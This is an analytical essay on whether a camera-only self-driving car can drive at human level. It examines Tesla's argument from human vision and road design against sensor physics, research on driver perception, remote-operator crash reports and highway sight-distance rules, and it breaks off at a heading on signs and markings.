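# Can a car drive as well as a person using cameras alone? The argument from roads designed for human eyes

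## The claim and the argument, step by step

A camera-only self-driving car uses cameras as its only sensors for perceiving its surroundings. The best-known advocate of this approach is Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs. Most other developers also use radar and lidar, including Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Musk and his engineers argue that people drive by sight and that road builders design signs and markings for human eyes, so a car with good enough cameras and a good enough neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) should be able to drive as well as a person. The main objection is that driving by sight also requires a general understanding of the world, which machines may lack.

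### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light that reaches it as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Each frame is rich in detail but does not include distances. Leaf Jiang, whose company makes camera-based 3D vision systems, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that software that infers distance from appearance may confuse an adult 50 metres away with a child 25 metres away. Engineers call the camera a passive sensor because it emits nothing and depends on sunlight, street lamps or headlights.

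Lidar is an active sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the reflection from an object 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the distance. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points, each with a measured position in space.

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow far better than light does, but it produces a coarser picture than sensors that use light. It also measures speed directly, because the echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). For a radar with a wavelength of four millimetres, a car approaching at 30 metres per second raises the frequency by about 15,000 cycles per second. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound too high for people to hear, and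 carmakers use them at short range, mostly for parking.

Most developers use sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the usual reason in a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). He said that cameras provide resolution and colour but do worse in darkness and glare, lidar provides three-dimensional structure, and radar measures speed and still works in bad weather.

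### Supervised and driverless operation

Tesla sells car owners a camera-only product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). Tesla describes it as a "driver assistance programme" in its subscription agreement for Australia and New Zealand. In supervised operation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for driving. Some of the statements below use the industry's numbered levels, in which level 2 is supervised assistance, level 4 is driverless operation within stated limits of place and conditions, and level 5 is driverless operation anywhere.

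The distinction between supervised and unsupervised driving matters for any claim that a car drives as well as a person, because a supervisor catches errors. A supervised car can be useful even if it makes mistakes that would be intolerable with no one in the driver's seat. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision researcher at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that an automatic braking system can miss the occasional pedestrian and still be acceptable, because it only supplements the driver. A system in complete control has a margin of error of fractions of a percent.

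Tesla has also begun driverless operation on a small scale. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the passenger seats. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Tesla's cars had covered 380,000 driverless miles by August 2026, compared with 220 million for Waymo.

### What "camera-only" leaves in the car

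The phrase "cameras alone" overstates the case a little, because a camera-only car still has sensors that measure the car itself. In *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, a transcript of the company's event, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, lists several of them: satellite positioning, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and turning, the angle of the steering wheel, and "wheel ticks", which count the rotation of the wheels. People have rough counterparts in the sense of balance and the speedometer, so these sensors don't undermine the comparison with a human driver.

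The choice of maps is separate from the choice of sensors, since a car could carry lidar and use no detailed map, or drive by cameras with one. Many developers survey a city in advance and store a high-definition map, which records lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in fine detail. Tesla avoids relying on such maps. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*, Karpathy explained in 2021 that the car uses its eight cameras to work out, as it drives, where the lanes run and which light governs which lane.

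Microphones are a borderline case. Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025) lists them among robotaxi sensors and gives the example of Waymo's, which pick up sirens and horns. Strictly, a car that uses microphones this way does not rely on cameras alone. This exception only slightly weakens the argument from human driving, since human drivers can also hear.

A car that drives using cameras alone may still have a neural network that learned from other sensors. In 2019 Karpathy described how Tesla used its cars' forward radar to label the distances of objects in camera images, so that the network could learn to predict those distances from the images alone. The vision system that replaced radar two years later was also trained on video with radar data attached.

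### How the claim arose

One of the earliest self-driving cars had no lidar or radar. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on the history of the two approaches, describes how the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with video cameras in 1994. The next year his team made a 1,600-kilometre journey on open roads, with the car driving itself 95% of the time. The system handled sudden changes ahead poorly because it judged distance by comparing successive frames, so it needed several frames to locate a car that had just cut in.

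Lidar and radar became the main sensors in the following decade, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a series of races for driverless vehicles. No entrant finished the desert race in 2004, but five did in 2005. The 2005 winner, Stanford University's "Stanley", combined five laser scanners with a colour camera and two radars. "Boss", the Carnegie Mellon car that won the 2007 race through a mock city, carried sensors worth more than $250,000. Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under the leader of the Stanley team and also combined several types of sensor.

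In May 2013 Musk called Google's sensors too expensive and wrote to Bloomberg that Tesla's own system "should be camera-based, not Lidar-based", as CleanTechnica (2013) reported. He was not yet arguing for cameras alone. At a press conference in October 2015 he said that full autonomy would need cameras and "maybe one forward RADAR" for driving fast into rain, snow or dust; Electrek's *Elon Musk says that the LIDAR Google uses in its self-driving car* prints the whole answer. In September 2016, according to Fortune (2016), Tesla announced that radar would become the primary sensor of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2017 Musk told a TED audience, "You can absolutely be superhuman with just cameras", as quoted on the blog of the accessory seller EVANNEX, though Tesla's cars still had radar at the time.

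Musk made the argument from road design in February 2018, on Tesla's earnings call for its 2017 results. An analyst asked why Tesla expected to reach full autonomy without lidar. Tesla's transcript, *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, records his reply that "the road system is geared towards passive optical". He said a car must therefore solve image recognition extremely well in any case, and that once it has, lidar has no point because it cannot read signs. He called lidar a "crutch" that would lead companies to a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. In the same answer he defended radar, saying that waves of about four millimetres pass through snow, rain, dust and fog.

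Tesla made the full case on 22 April 2019, at an investor event it called Autonomy Day. Musk opened by calling lidar "a fool's errand" and saying that anyone relying on it is "doomed". Karpathy gave the reasons. He reminded the audience that they had driven there using their own neural nets and vision, and said, "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". Roads, signs and traffic lights, he said, are "all designed for human visual consumption". He showed a 3D reconstruction of a street that software had made from six seconds of video, and said the information is "there in the sensor" and only needs extracting. He also called lidar a shortcut around the problem of recognition.

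Musk made the best-known version of the argument in two posts in 2021. On 29 April he wrote that full self-driving would require solving "a major part of real-world AI", because "the entire road system is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers". Gizmodo (2021) reproduced the post in a sceptical article. In October he wrote that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", and inferred that cameras and silicon neural nets are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving". Contrary Research quotes that post in full. Musk had already used this reasoning inside Tesla. According to a New York Times investigation of December 2021, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, he had repeatedly told the Autopilot team that people drive with only two eyes and that cars should manage with cameras alone. Three people who worked on the project said he saw this as a return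 to first principles.

Tesla changed its hardware between those posts. In May 2021 it announced that it would stop fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built for North America, and in 2022 it dropped radar from the Model S and Model X. In October 2022 it also began leaving out the twelve ultrasonic sensors on each car, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y; the Model S and Model X were to follow in 2023. When it announced this last change, Tesla said that a vision-based "occupancy network" would replace the ultrasonic sensors. Some parking and summoning functions were to be limited or inactive until the new software could match them.

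Musk has since repeated and extended the argument. On an earnings call in early 2025, he said again that people drive without lasers in their eyes. Later that year, in AI Magazine (2025), he compared a person's two eyes and biological neural net with a car's eight cameras and silicon neural net, and said "it really follows" that the car should do dramatically better.

### The premises

These statements fit together into an argument with four premises.

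1. People drive using sight and a brain.
2. Engineers build roads for people to read by sight, so the light that reaches a car carries the information that driving requires.
3. Cameras capture as much of that information as eyes do.
4. A machine can extract from the cameras' signal what a brain extracts from the eyes' signal.
5. Therefore a camera-only car can drive at human level.

The argument's premises are the human premise, the road premise, the camera premise and the extraction premise, each named after its subject. "Human level" means crash rates no worse than those of a stated group of human drivers on comparable roads. Musk and Karpathy don't specify the group in their statements.

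Let E be the signal that a driver's eyes send to the brain, and C the signal that a car's cameras send to its computer. The human premise is that the brain computes some function f that turns E into human-level driving. The camera premise is that another function h recovers from C everything in E that f uses. If both premises hold, there is a function, f(h(C)), that turns camera images into human-level driving. The extraction premise adds the hard part, which is that engineers can find this function, or one about as good, and run it in a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in a car.

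The argument does not need the premise that roads were designed for human eyes. If people drive using the light that reaches their eyes, then that light carries enough information however the road was designed, and people also drive along farm tracks with no signs. Road design does support the claim that a self-driving car needs at least some cameras, because the colour of a traffic light and the words on a roadworks sign reach a car only as light. Musk used the point this way in 2018, when he said that lidar cannot read signs. It is a good reason to reject a car with lidar and no cameras, but it is not an objection to Waymo, whose fifth-generation car carries 29 cameras to Tesla's eight.

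Of the remaining premises, the human premise looks the safest, although drivers also hear and feel the motion of the car and use a lifetime of knowledge gained outside driving. Tesla has said the least publicly about the camera premise. Karpathy's street clip supports it by showing that ordinary video contains three-dimensional structure, but a single clip doesn't establish what the same cameras record on an unlit road or against a low sun.

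The argument depends most on the extraction premise. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) quotes Karpathy's remarks on it from June 2021. He said that people obviously drive with vision, that the big question was whether synthetic neural networks could do the same, and that Tesla's answer was "an unequivocal yes". But he was addressing a fairly narrow question, whether a network could work out the depth, velocity and acceleration of nearby objects from video. Understanding what those objects are about to do is a larger problem, as Musk had acknowledged two months earlier when he wrote that a major part of real-world AI had to be solved first. According to Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he also told investors that self-driving was one of the hardest technical problems that had ever existed. So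 in 2021 the argument's own proponents treated its fourth premise as an open research problem.

### What an existence proof gives

The argument treats human driving as an existence proof, which in mathematics shows that something exists without necessarily showing how to construct it. The other side of the debate accepts this proof. "Humans can drive with just eyes, so there's that proof of existence," Dolgov said in the talk that CleanTechnica quotes.

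The proof is a strong argument against one view, that safe driving without lidar or radar is impossible because visible light does not carry the necessary information, since about a billion people already drive by sight. It also gives engineers reason to think that the search for such a system is not hopeless, even after decades of difficulty.

Human driving shows that a complete system of eyes, brain and upbringing can drive, but a camera-only car replaces every part of that system. This proof would apply automatically to an exact copy. For a car with eight fixed cameras and a network trained on driving data, it applies only to the extent that the camera and extraction premises are true, so human driving cannot be evidence for those two premises. They have to be established by studying cameras and machines. The proof also doesn't show when such a car will be possible, what it will cost,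 or whether today's methods will lead to it.

The argument from human drivers also supports cameras only up to the human level. This was the central point of Dolgov's talk. For roughly matching people, or for building an assistance product, he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go". For full autonomy well beyond human performance, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Dolgov sells the rival product, and a talk is no substitute for data, but his logic is right. Musk's claim that a car with eight cameras should be dramatically better than a person needs support beyond the example of people. There are other reasons to expect this, such as that a computer does not get drunk or tired and that eight cameras can watch every direction at once, but they need their own evidence.

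Critics of the inference often point to aircraft. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but passenger aircraft do not flap their wings. Engineers kept the wing's lift, used engines for propulsion, and built machines that fly faster and carry more than any bird. By the same reasoning, the fact that human drivers have eyes and no lidar does not show how a good self-driving car should be built.

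The analogy with flight correctly shows that people doing something one way does not make it the right way to do it, but it breaks down in two places. People designed roads for eyes and did not design the air for birds, so a car cannot abandon vision as an aircraft abandons flapping. Multi-sensor cars also keep their cameras and add lidar and radar to them. A closer parallel is a pilot who looks out of the window and also has instruments for flying in cloud. Even this parallel does not settle whether a camera-only car can reach human level. Small flapping machines do fly, and the objection to using them as airliners is a practical one.

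### Four conclusions

Musk's statements move among four conclusions that differ a good deal in strength. The table gives the additional claims that each would require.

| Conclusion | What it requires beyond the four premises |
|---|---|
| A camera-only car can in principle drive at human level | Nothing |
| Camera-only is the best practical route to a self-driving car | Cost, development time and attainable safety compare well with those of multi-sensor cars |
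| Camera-only is the only route to a car that drives anywhere | Every multi-sensor design fails to work beyond particular places |
| Other sensors add nothing, or do harm | Cameras already yield everything useful in all conditions, or fusion introduces more error than it removes |

Only the first follows from the argument as stated, and then only if the camera and extraction premises are true.

The case for the second conclusion is economic. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect training data from all of them. By Miller's figures for 2019, the added equipment cost perhaps $2,000 per Tesla and more than $100,000 per Waymo vehicle, while Tesla had over a billion miles of data and Waymo about 10 million. This is a serious argument,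 and it would be just as strong if people did not drive by sight, provided that cameras worked.

Unlike the point about human anatomy, the argument from cost can also change as prices do. According to Contrary Research, a lidar unit cost about $75,000 when Musk first complained about the price, and some units that carmakers now put in personal vehicles cost a few hundred dollars. Dolgov's objection is about time. He argues that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times the effort of the one before, so the approach that improves fastest at the start may level off before it is safe enough to drive with no one in the driver's seat. In *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019), the writer Brad Templeton described the same disagreement as two bets. Tesla bet that self-driving needs superb computer vision anyway, so time spent on lidar is wasted. Most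 other teams bet that lidar and somewhat weaker vision would get a working car on the road sooner. Both sides could accept that camera-only driving is possible.

The third conclusion, in Musk's post of October 2021, goes further than the argument supports because it includes the word "only". People drive with eyes, which shows that one general solution uses eyes. To show that it is the only one, Musk would have to rule out the others, and his attempts to do so concern detailed maps more than sensors. At Autonomy Day he called high-definition maps a mistake because a system that depends on them becomes "extremely brittle" when the road changes. If he is right, that counts against depending on maps, but not against a multi-sensor car that reads the road as it goes.

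Musk has given two reasons for the fourth conclusion. The first is that extra sensors confuse the system when they disagree with the cameras. The second is that they are redundant. *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019) reports him saying that lidar is "worthless" once vision is solved. This second reason depends on what "solved" means. If it means that the car sees as well as a person, lidar and radar could still help where people see badly, such as in fog and on dark roads. If it means that cameras provide everything a car could ever use, the example of human drivers doesn't support it, since human drivers hit things in fog. Musk himself has said that radar can be useful. In 2018 he valued it for working through snow and fog, and in 2021, the year Tesla removed it, he told Electrek that "a very high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Carscoops quotes that remark along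 with his caveat that no such radar existed yet.

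## Whether people drive by sight alone

The argument depends on the premise that people drive using sight and a brain. Writers on road safety often support this premise with the claim that 90% of the information a driver uses is visual. Higgins and Wood (1996) remarked that it is "virtually impossible" to read about driving without meeting this claim, and asked whether any evidence supported the eyesight standards for driving licences that accompanied the claim.

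### The 90% figure

Sivak (1996), in *The Information That Drivers Use*, searched the citations behind the percentage of drivers' information said to be visual and reviewed the evidence. He found no data from which anyone could derive an accurate figure, and no system of measurement in which such a percentage would mean anything. A researcher could count the raw signal that reaches each sense organ, the facts on which a driver acts, or the driving tasks that fail when one sense is missing, and each count would give a different answer. Sivak still thought the information was probably mostly visual, but he objected to the precise figure and to researchers repeating it without checking it.

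Evans (2004), in *Driver performance*, a chapter of a traffic safety textbook, still saw no reason to disagree with a 1972 statement that vision supplies more than 90% of the information drivers use. He has better evidence than this figure that vision dominates. When experienced drivers switch to a car whose steering wheel needs more or less turning for the same bend, they turn it until the view ahead looks right and hardly notice how far their hands have moved. They don't take corners too sharply or drift out of their lane. Learners notice the difference more, and it can affect their driving.

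Nobody can measure how much each sense contributes to driving, so a better test of the premise is to look at what drivers use each sense for and how well they drive without it.

### What drivers take from the scene

In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) proposed that a driver looks for the "field of safe travel", all the paths the car could take without hitting anything. Within the field lies the minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road the car would cover in an emergency stop. A safe driver keeps the zone well inside the field. If the headlamps light 60 metres of road and the car needs 75 metres to stop, the field is 0.8 times as long as the zone, and the driver cannot stop in time for something that first appears at the edge of the light. Gibson and Crooks believed that drivers keep the ratio of field to zone constant. They concluded that better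 brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn how short the new stopping zone was and leave less room.

Some edges of the field are solid, such as a kerb or the car in front. Others are places where an obstacle might appear, such as a junction or the limit of the headlamp beam. A driver can see a junction but has to know that cars come out of junctions. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* (Grüner and Ansorge, 2017) therefore sets the 1938 account beside the psychologist Mica Endsley's later model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the things in a scene, understanding what they mean for one's own goals, and anticipating what will happen next. An inexperienced driver may perceive everything that an experienced one does and still fail at the second level. The first level depends on the quality of the signal from the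 eyes or cameras, and the other two depend on the brain or computer that interprets it.

Researchers have studied steering in most detail, because they can record where a driver looks and compare it with what the hands do. Land and Lee (1994), in *Where we look when we steer*, recorded this on a winding one-way road around a hill in Edinburgh, where drivers had no oncoming traffic to watch. The drivers looked mostly at the "tangent point", where the line of sight just touches the inside edge of a bend. They sought it out one to two seconds before each bend and kept returning to it. Their steering followed the direction of their gaze by about 0.8 seconds.

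The geometry explains why this point is useful. Let θ be the angle between the car's heading and the tangent point, d the driver's distance from the inside edge of the road, and r the radius of the bend. Then cos θ = (r − d)/r. For small angles cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2, which gives

1/r ≈ θ²/2d.

The curvature of the bend, 1/r, determines how far the driver must turn the wheel. For a driver 1.5 metres from the edge who sees the tangent point 10 degrees to one side, the radius r is about 100 metres. A driver who keeps a steady distance from the edge can therefore steer using that angle alone.

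Whether drivers normally look at the tangent point in a curve is in dispute. Itkonen, Pekkanen and Lappi (2015), in *Driver Gaze Behavior Is Different in Normal Curve Driving*, asked people either to drive normally or to look at the tangent point on purpose. The two instructions produced clearly different eye movements, and in normal driving the eyes seemed to follow points on the car's own future path. The tangent point and the future path lie so close together in the driver's view that gaze direction alone hardly separates them. The argument about cameras does not depend on which one drivers look at, since a forward-facing camera records both.

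Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, tested how little of the road a driver needs to see, using a simple simulator that could hide all of the road except strips of its edges one degree high. With only a distant strip visible, drivers matched the curves well but wandered within the lane. With only a near strip, they stayed in the lane but steered in jerks, because they had less than half a second to react to each movement of the edge. With one distant and one near strip together, they drove as well as with the whole road in view. At low speed, a single near strip was enough. Some later researchers suspect that the simulator's slow refresh rate caused part of this pattern, so the details are less certain than the main result, that following a road takes very little visual information. That result is consistent with early engineering work, since Dickmanns's camera-guided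 Mercedes was already doing most of its own motorway driving in 1995.

Lappi (2022), in *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, reviews evidence that drivers keep returning their gaze to the stretch of road they will reach in one to two seconds, and glance quickly from there at mirrors, signs, instruments and other road users. People make two to four fixations a second and see fine detail only at the centre of each one. A driver passing a cyclist on a bend looks back and forth between the cyclist and the road edge, spending about half a second on each. Drivers learn where to look. An instructor turning a corner looks up to 50 degrees into the bend, while learners in their first lesson look straight ahead along the bonnet.

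### Hearing, balance and touch

Lappi also points out that the driver's brain combines sight with sound, balance, touch and the sense of where the limbs are, and that feedback other than sight matters for judging the car's stability. So people do not literally drive by sight alone. This does not defeat the argument if people can drive without the other senses, or if a camera-only car has something that replaces them.

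Hearing contributes to the sense of speed. Evans describes two experiments in which passengers estimated a car's speed without seeing the speedometer. On average they were right to within about 5 km/h, but with their hearing restricted they underestimated the speed by about 8 km/h. Blindfolded passengers, who could hear and feel the car but not see, made no systematic error. In a driving simulator, people were worse at holding a set speed with the sound off.

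People judge speed rather poorly by sight. In a British test-track experiment, drivers with covered speedometers tried to double a speed of 30 mph and reached only 44 mph on average. When they tried to halve 60 mph, they slowed to 38. The error grows after a long fast drive. After 40 miles at 70 mph, people who tried to slow to 40 mph without a speedometer slowed only to 53. The law requires a speedometer in every car, and Evans notes that speed is the only quantity drivers must judge for which it requires an instrument. A speedometer usually works from the rotation of the wheels or the gearbox, so human drivers already rely on a wheel sensor, though they read it by eye. The "wheel ticks" in a camera-only car supply the same measurement directly.

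Many countries, including the United States, license deaf people to drive, so a person can drive without hearing. A licence is weaker evidence about crash rates, because deaf and hearing drivers may differ in how much, where and how carefully they drive. Sirens are the clearest example of sound giving drivers information that sight does not. A hearing driver can hear a siren from around a corner, before the ambulance is in view, while a deaf driver has to notice the flashing lights or other cars pulling aside. Cameras that cover every direction help with an ambulance approaching from behind, but they cannot see around the corner either. A developer who wants that warning has to add microphones, as Waymo does.

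The sense of balance helps drivers see. At a street corner, drivers turn their heads into the bend before the car turns. As the car rotates, their heads turn back relative to it at almost the same speed, which keeps their view on the exit of the corner. The likely cause is a reflex in which the balance organs of the inner ear detect rotation and the neck muscles cancel it. A fixed camera can't turn to compensate, but software can correct for the car's rotation with readings from the inertial unit.

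People can also follow a road in simulators and video games in which the seat doesn't move, so they don't need the feeling of motion to steer. They need it more when the car begins to slide. A driver may feel the rear of the car move sideways, or feel less resistance in the steering, before the view ahead has changed much. Electronic stability control, which is standard on modern cars, compares the steering angle with the car's measured rotation and brakes individual wheels when the two don't match. It uses no camera, lidar or radar, so a camera-only car can have it and be better equipped than a person to detect a slide.

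### Driving with poor sight

Driving does not seem to depend on sight in a simple way. Evans reports that many studies over several decades have found no clear relationship between crash risk and visual acuity, the ability to make out fine detail. Crash rates are lowest at about age 45, when acuity, contrast sensitivity and resistance to glare have already begun to decline.

Losing the use of one eye also has what Evans calls a modest and uncertain effect on safety, and the agency that licenses American interstate truck drivers accepts people with one working eye. This is partly because most distances a driver has to judge lie between 5 and 500 metres, and the slight difference between the two eyes' views helps little with objects outside the car. Drivers depend more on cues that one eye can supply, such as the familiar size of a car or truck. These cues can also mislead them, as when a motorcycle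 looks further away than a truck at the same distance. One-eyed drivers are good evidence that a machine does not need to copy human stereo vision to drive.

The "useful field of view", the area from which a person can take in useful information in a single glance, does predict crashes. It depends on attention as well as on the eye. Drivers notice less at the edges of their view as traffic gets more demanding. When a hazard appears, novices lose more of their peripheral awareness than experienced drivers do and take longer to recover it. The contrast between the two measures suggests that differences in safety among licensed drivers come more from what the brain does with the image than from the quality of the image, which is consistent with how often inattention contributes to crashes.

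A camera's sharpness may still matter a good deal. Licensing tests remove the people who see worst, so these studies compare drivers who all see fairly well. People who know their sight is failing may also drive more slowly or stay at home after dark, which would hide some of the danger. Acuity also matters more for some parts of driving than for others. Grüner and Ansorge explain that low light makes it much harder to detect and recognize objects, but has less effect on keeping in lane and keeping a distance. A driver at night can therefore steer perfectly well without realizing how much less likely they are to spot a pedestrian. Deaths per mile are higher at night than by day, although alcohol and tiredness contribute to that too.

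### Remote driving as a test

None of this evidence separates the camera premise from the extraction premise. When a camera-only car makes a mistake, the cameras may have missed something or the software may have misread it. Remote driving offers a way to tell the two apart, because a person driving a car through its video feeds interprets the road with a human brain but receives only what the cameras record. In the notation used earlier, the remote driver applies the brain's function f to the cameras' signal C instead of the eyes' signal E.

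If remote drivers crashed no more often than ordinary drivers on the same roads, the cameras would have to provide enough information for human-level driving there, and any remaining shortfall when the car drives itself would come from its software. A higher crash rate among remote drivers would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the cameras, the delay, the screens or the way the operators work.

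Remote driving differs from remote assistance, in which a person advises a car that continues to drive itself. Waymo uses remote assistance. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff give guidance the car can accept or reject, and that they do not steer it. The one exception is that a trained agent can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which Waymo said it had never done outside training. The letter was part of an inquiry in which Markey's office asked seven companies 14 questions, including one about the delay on the link between car and operator.

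According to the technology news site TechSpot, Tesla told Markey in March 2026 that remote operators may take control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

Some companies routinely have people drive cars remotely. In 2024 the German company Vay began a service in Las Vegas in which a remote driver brings a rental car to the customer, who then gets in and drives it. This is some evidence that video carries enough information for a person to drive in town, but it doesn't show how often remote drivers crash compared with drivers in their seats.

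Tesla's record is the only one of these that includes detailed accounts of crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. According to the account reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. In May 2026 a car in Houston got stuck in a dead-end street, and its operator steered it across a grassy slope into a hidden tree stump at 2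 mph.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five such crashes in the NHTSA reports published by November. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The newsletter contrasts this with more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, none of which describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. The contrast reflects company policy and is weak evidence about cameras, since Waymo's staff don't drive the cars.

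Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but this must be true because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the public figures are consistent with five crashes in fifty takeovers, which would be a terrible record, or five in fifty thousand, which would be a good one.

Several other things make these crashes hard to interpret, starting with delay. A driver acts, sees the result and corrects, and delay makes each correction late. At 9 mph a car covers about a metre in a quarter of a second, easily enough to make it scrape a barricade it would otherwise have cleared. At 65 mph it covers more than seven metres. Delay should do most harm to the near-road corrections in Land and Horwood's experiment, which drivers have less than half a second to make even without it. The car's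 own computer avoids this delay because it doesn't receive the images over a mobile network.

The remote operator also gets a worse picture than the car's computer, because video is usually compressed for sending over a mobile network and a screen flattens a wide scene into a small area. The operator doesn't feel the car tilt or hear the tyres. A driver in the seat knows at once when a front wheel begins to climb a kerb, but a remote driver has to notice it in the image. A camera-only car can register the bump through its inertial unit, so in this respect the remote driver has less information than the software.

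Operators take over after the car has failed to cope, so they face a harder mix of streets than an ordinary driver does. They also haven't spent the previous few minutes watching what is going on nearby, as a driver normally would have. However, they move at walking or jogging pace and can stop at almost any moment, which ought to make the job easier. The collisions with a fence and a barricade at those speeds seem to count against the arrangement as a whole, but the reports don't make clear whether the operator failed to see the object, misjudged its distance or reacted too late. The collision with the stump is even weaker evidence, because grass concealed the stump and a person in the driver's seat might well have hit it too.

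A cleaner experiment would have the same drivers take the same car over the same route twice, once looking through the windscreen and once with the windows covered, watching screens wired directly to the cameras. They would still feel the road and there would be no network delay, so any difference in their driving would come from the cameras and screens. Tesla lets its remote operators drive only below 10 mph, so even a perfect record under its present rules would support the camera premise only at those speeds.

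### What the argument needs from people

The original formula, in which the brain turns the eyes' signal E into driving, is too simple. A fuller version is f(E, N, K), where N stands for the signals from hearing, balance and touch, and K for what the driver knows. The argument for cameras does not depend on people driving without N, because a camera-only car has sensors that measure speed, rotation and steering angle more precisely than the human body does. The car lacks only a replacement for hearing, and a microphone costs very little.

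K is different because no sensor supplies it. Drivers know that a child may follow a ball into the road, and they learned much of this kind of knowledge long before their first driving lesson. The evidence supports the human premise well if it means that a person needs only light and a few motion signals from outside while driving, but it does not support the stronger reading, that the images themselves contain everything needed to drive.

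## How roads are designed to be read by eye, and what follows from it

The road premise starts from the claim that engineers build roads for people to read by sight, which their manuals confirm. They calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see, how large the letters on a sign must be and how well the sign must reflect headlamps. It is harder to say whether light carries all the information a driver needs, because engineers design only part of what a driver meets on the road.

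### How far ahead a driver must see

American engineers work from AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways* (2019), a guide from the association of state highway departments that they usually call the Green Book. One of its basic quantities is the stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see in order to stop before an obstacle. A car keeps its speed v for the time t that the driver takes to react, then slows at a steady rate a, so the distance is

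SSD = vt + v²/2a.

TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, the Texas transport department's version of the rule, sets the driver's reaction time at 2.5 seconds and the deceleration at 11.2 feet per second squared, about a third of gravitational acceleration. At 60 mph, a car moves at 88 feet per second. It covers about 220 feet before the driver brakes and about 346 feet while slowing down, for a total of 566 feet, or 173 metres. Engineers round this up to 570 feet.

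The rule also fixes the two ends of the line of sight. Engineers assume that the driver's eyes are 3.5 feet above the road and that the object ahead is 2 feet high, the height of a car's tail lights. These heights matter most on hills. If the top of a hill curves like a circle of radius R, a driver whose eyes are at height e can see an object of height h from a distance of about

S = √(2Re) + √(2Rh).

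For S to be 570 feet, R has to be about 15,000 feet, which agrees with the Green Book's minimum for a 60 mph road. On that hill, the driver would first see six-inch-high debris from about 450 feet, well short of the design distance. A roof-mounted lidar unit 6.5 feet up would have a clear line to the tail lights from nearly 690 feet. Engineers guarantee a clear line of sight, which cameras and lidar can both use, so this part of road design gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

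The assumptions are generous to drivers. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, 95% of drivers' eyes are more than 3.5 feet above the road, and more than 90% of drivers react within 2.5 seconds. An average driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes harder, needs only about 320 feet to stop from 60 mph. A computer might do better still. FHWA says most vehicles can brake at 0.4 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) on a wet road even with bald tyres. At that rate, a car that began braking half a second after an object came into view would stop from 60 mph in about 345 feet, leaving over 200 feet of the design distance unused.

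This only helps a computer that recognises the object as quickly as a person would. AASHTO says the stopping distances are usually sufficient for "reasonably competent and alert drivers" and sets a longer "decision sight distance" for places where drivers have to interpret something confusing or choose between manoeuvres.

Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, checked the design assumptions against 3,921 crashes and near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,400 people driving their own cars. The average driver took 1.3 seconds to react, and 10% took longer than 2.2 seconds. They calculated that about 3% of these drivers would have needed more than the design distance of 570 feet to stop from 60 mph. They propose assuming a reaction time of 2.2 seconds and slightly harder braking, which would cut that distance to 525 feet.

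They also found that freeway stretches where drivers could see no more than 495 feet at the worst point had 0.43 crashes per million vehicle-miles, against 0.25 where drivers could see about 1,000 feet. The stretches may differ in other ways too, and the two rates come from only 104 and 80 crashes. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the road premise.

### Signs and markings

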